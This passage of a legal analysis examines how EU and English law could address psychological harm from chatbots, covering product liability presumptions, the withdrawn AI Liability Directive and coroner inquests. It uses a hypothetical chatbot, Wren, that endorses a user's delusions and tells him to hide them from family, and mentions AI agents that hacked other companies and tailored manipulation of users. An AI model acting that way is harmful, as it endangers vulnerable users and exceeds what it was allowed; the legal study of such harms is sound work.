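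Consumer law considers the effect on an average person, but under the guidelines regulators may examine the effect on specific people if a system tailors its manipulation to each user. A chat log would then be direct evidence of the technique, though not of what the user would otherwise have done.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended Article 5 this year but left its bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a new prohibition, effective December 2, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the rule on intimate images depends on whether the person explicitly consented. A regulator can therefore enforce it without showing that anyone's behavior changed or that the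 image caused an injury, which makes it much simpler to apply than the ban on manipulation.

Enforcement has been slow. National authorities do most of it, and each country had to name a single point of contact by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, began inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls these inquiries the first test of the rules, but they concern AI agents that hacked other companies, not the manipulation of users. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

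The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on September 17, is better suited to companion chatbots. It would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies," according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*. It would also cover many general-purpose chatbots. A regulator would have to show a risk of dependency, but not that dependency leads to illness. Evidence of that risk is easier to collect, since the British trial detected signs of dependency within a month, though only in adults. Roeingh asks how a company could test for harm that may take longer to appear.

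### The new law on defective products

A fine on Wren's maker would not compensate anyone Wren had injured. Those users would have to sue under national law, which the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will partly standardize. The directive covers products that companies first put on the market after December 8, 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, so the new rules will not apply to claims from people who say GPT-4o harmed them. It is less clear whether the new rules apply when a company puts a new model into an app it launched years ago. A claimant would argue that such a large change creates a new product.

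The directive settles several questions that American courts haven't settled. Software is a product, even if people use it for free. Compensable injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health," so a claim for psychosis or severe depression doesn't need a physical injury. Loneliness or a few wasted months wouldn't count without a medical condition. Companies can't use their terms of service to limit what they owe an injured person.

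Classifying software as a product may not make its maker liable for all its output. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its replies are also just information. But producing suitable replies is a chatbot's main function, whereas a newspaper works properly whatever its columnists recommend, so a court could well treat dangerous replies as a fault in the software.

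The directive also treats shared blame differently than most American states do. The company's liability can fall if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party's act also contributed. If a user with delusions killed his mother and a defect in the chatbot was a cause, the company could owe her family full damages, with no deduction for his share of the blame.

Member states have until December 9 to put the directive into national law. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a country that misses the deadline could leave its residents with weaker claims for a while. Its courts would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

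### When a court presumes causation

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 lets a court presume the defect or the causal link in certain circumstances.

Suppose Tomas, a 24-year-old with no history of mental illness, starts using a version of Wren that launched in 2027. He tells it that his neighbors may be watching him. Over six weeks Wren repeatedly agrees and advises him not to tell his family, and he is hospitalized with psychosis.

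| What Tomas shows | What the court presumes | How the company could answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company withheld evidence it had to disclose | A defect | Prove with other evidence that Wren was safe |
| Wren broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Show that the breach didn't make Wren unsafe |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | Show that Wren worked as it should |
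| Wren is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Show that he was already psychotic |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | Show that the link is unlikely, or that something else made him ill |

Tomas would begin with his chat log and hospital records. If these make his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. He could ask for its tests of how Wren responds to delusions. This disclosure rule would be a large change in countries such as Germany, where claimants have few ways to obtain an opponent's internal documents. The company could also ask for his records, and the judge can protect its trade secrets.

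If the company refused to disclose the tests, the court would presume that Wren was defective, but not that the defect caused his psychosis. A breach of the AI Act might also establish a defect, if the court accepts that the breached rule was a product-safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries.

A court can most easily presume causation when the defect obviously explains the damage, such as when a car's brakes fail and it hits a wall. Tomas would have to persuade the court that psychosis is "typically consistent" with a chatbot that endorses delusions. The few published cases give some support, but a judge could easily decide that psychosis is not yet an established result of such a defect.

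He would therefore probably rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty. Much depends on what "likely" means, which the directive doesn't define. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40 percent chance that Wren caused the psychosis. An American jury would have to reject the claim. A European court might presume causation if it decided that 40 percent is enough to be "likely". If the word means more than 50 percent, the presumption would add little in a country that already uses that standard. It would still help in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true.

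The company could then rebut the presumption. Its best evidence would be a message Tomas sent a friend before installing Wren, saying that his neighbors were watching him. That would largely defeat the claim that Wren started his illness, though he could still argue that Wren made it worse. A replay in which a well-designed chatbot gave similar replies would cast doubt on the claim that Wren was defective. Evidence of drug use or a strong family history of psychosis would help the company less, because neither rules out Wren as another cause. The directive doesn't specify how strong the rebuttal has to be.

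The company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense looks weak for a chatbot launched in 2027, after two years of published reports about delusions. Under the directive, Tomas couldn't prove a defect just by pointing out that the company later released a safer version.

European judges could already reason in a similar way. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Frenchman who had developed multiple sclerosis soon after hepatitis B vaccinations. It held that national judges could find both a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* recounts. His family relied on the timing, the lack of any personal or family history of the disease, and the number of similar reports. Tomas has the same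 three kinds of evidence. But the court also said that national law can't treat causation as automatically established whenever a fixed list of such facts is present.

### Objections to the presumptions

Companies object that the presumption for excessive difficulty can favour claimants because the science is weak. If nobody knows whether chatbots can cause psychosis, every claimant will find causation excessively difficult to prove. The company would then have to prove that its chatbot did not cause a particular person's psychosis. A small developer might settle a bad claim because it can't afford the experts, and requests for internal documents could add to the pressure to settle.

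Claimants answer that companies created much of the difficulty, because companies hold the models, test results and usage data and decide which studies to run. Consumer groups wanted the EU to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer from the start, because even under Article 10 an injured person has to pay for enough expert evidence to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Both sides have a point, but the companies' objection is stronger where general causation is unproven. A judge who treats difficulty in finding evidence as if it were evidence will sometimes hold a company liable for an illness that would have happened anyway. A court can avoid most of this danger by requiring real evidence that the defect can cause the claimant's kind of illness, then using the presumption to settle whether it caused this claimant's illness. That would help Tomas if researchers had shown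 that endorsing delusions makes them worse, but not if he had only a disturbing transcript.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness rather than a defective product. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In a case like Tomas's, it would have helped link careless training to Wren's replies, but not those replies to his psychosis.

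*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October over whether to bring the rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake." Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, and wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act lets regulators punish companies and doesn't itself compensate anyone, so it can't replace a liability law. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed another gap, how to assign responsibility when several companies build, adapt and supply the same system.

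Reviving the 2022 text would do little for most people with psychological injuries, who would still have to prove the hardest part of their case. It could help with losses that the product directive doesn't cover, or with claims against a business that used a chatbot carelessly but didn't make it.

### What an inquest can establish

In England, which is outside the EU, a coroner can examine the cause of a death at an inquest, which establishes who died, and when, where and how. By law, the inquest's conclusion may not appear to determine anyone's civil liability or a named person's criminal liability.

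Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. According to evidence at her 2022 inquest, she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 items on Instagram in her last six months, including about 2,100 on depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way," and noted that algorithms had selected some of it without her requesting it.

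That wording resembles California's substantial-factor test, and coroners also use the more-likely-than-not standard of proof. But Walker didn't have to decide whether Instagram was defective, whether Meta had been careless or how much harm a safer design would have prevented. A civil court would have to decide those questions itself. His finding is good evidence that an independent official who examined the material and heard from company executives thought it mattered, but it doesn't prove that the same material would harm other teenagers.

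An inquest into a death after chatbot use could be similarly valuable to a family, because the coroner can investigate even if they haven't identified a defect and can't afford a lawsuit. The coroner may have trouble getting the chat logs, though. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can demand data on a coroner's behalf about a dead child's use of online services, but the Act doesn't cover every chatbot.

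Coroners can also recommend changes to prevent further deaths. Walker wrote to Meta, Pinterest and other companies, and to the government, suggesting separate platforms for children and adults. Recipients have 56 days to reply, but they don't have to do what the coroner suggests.
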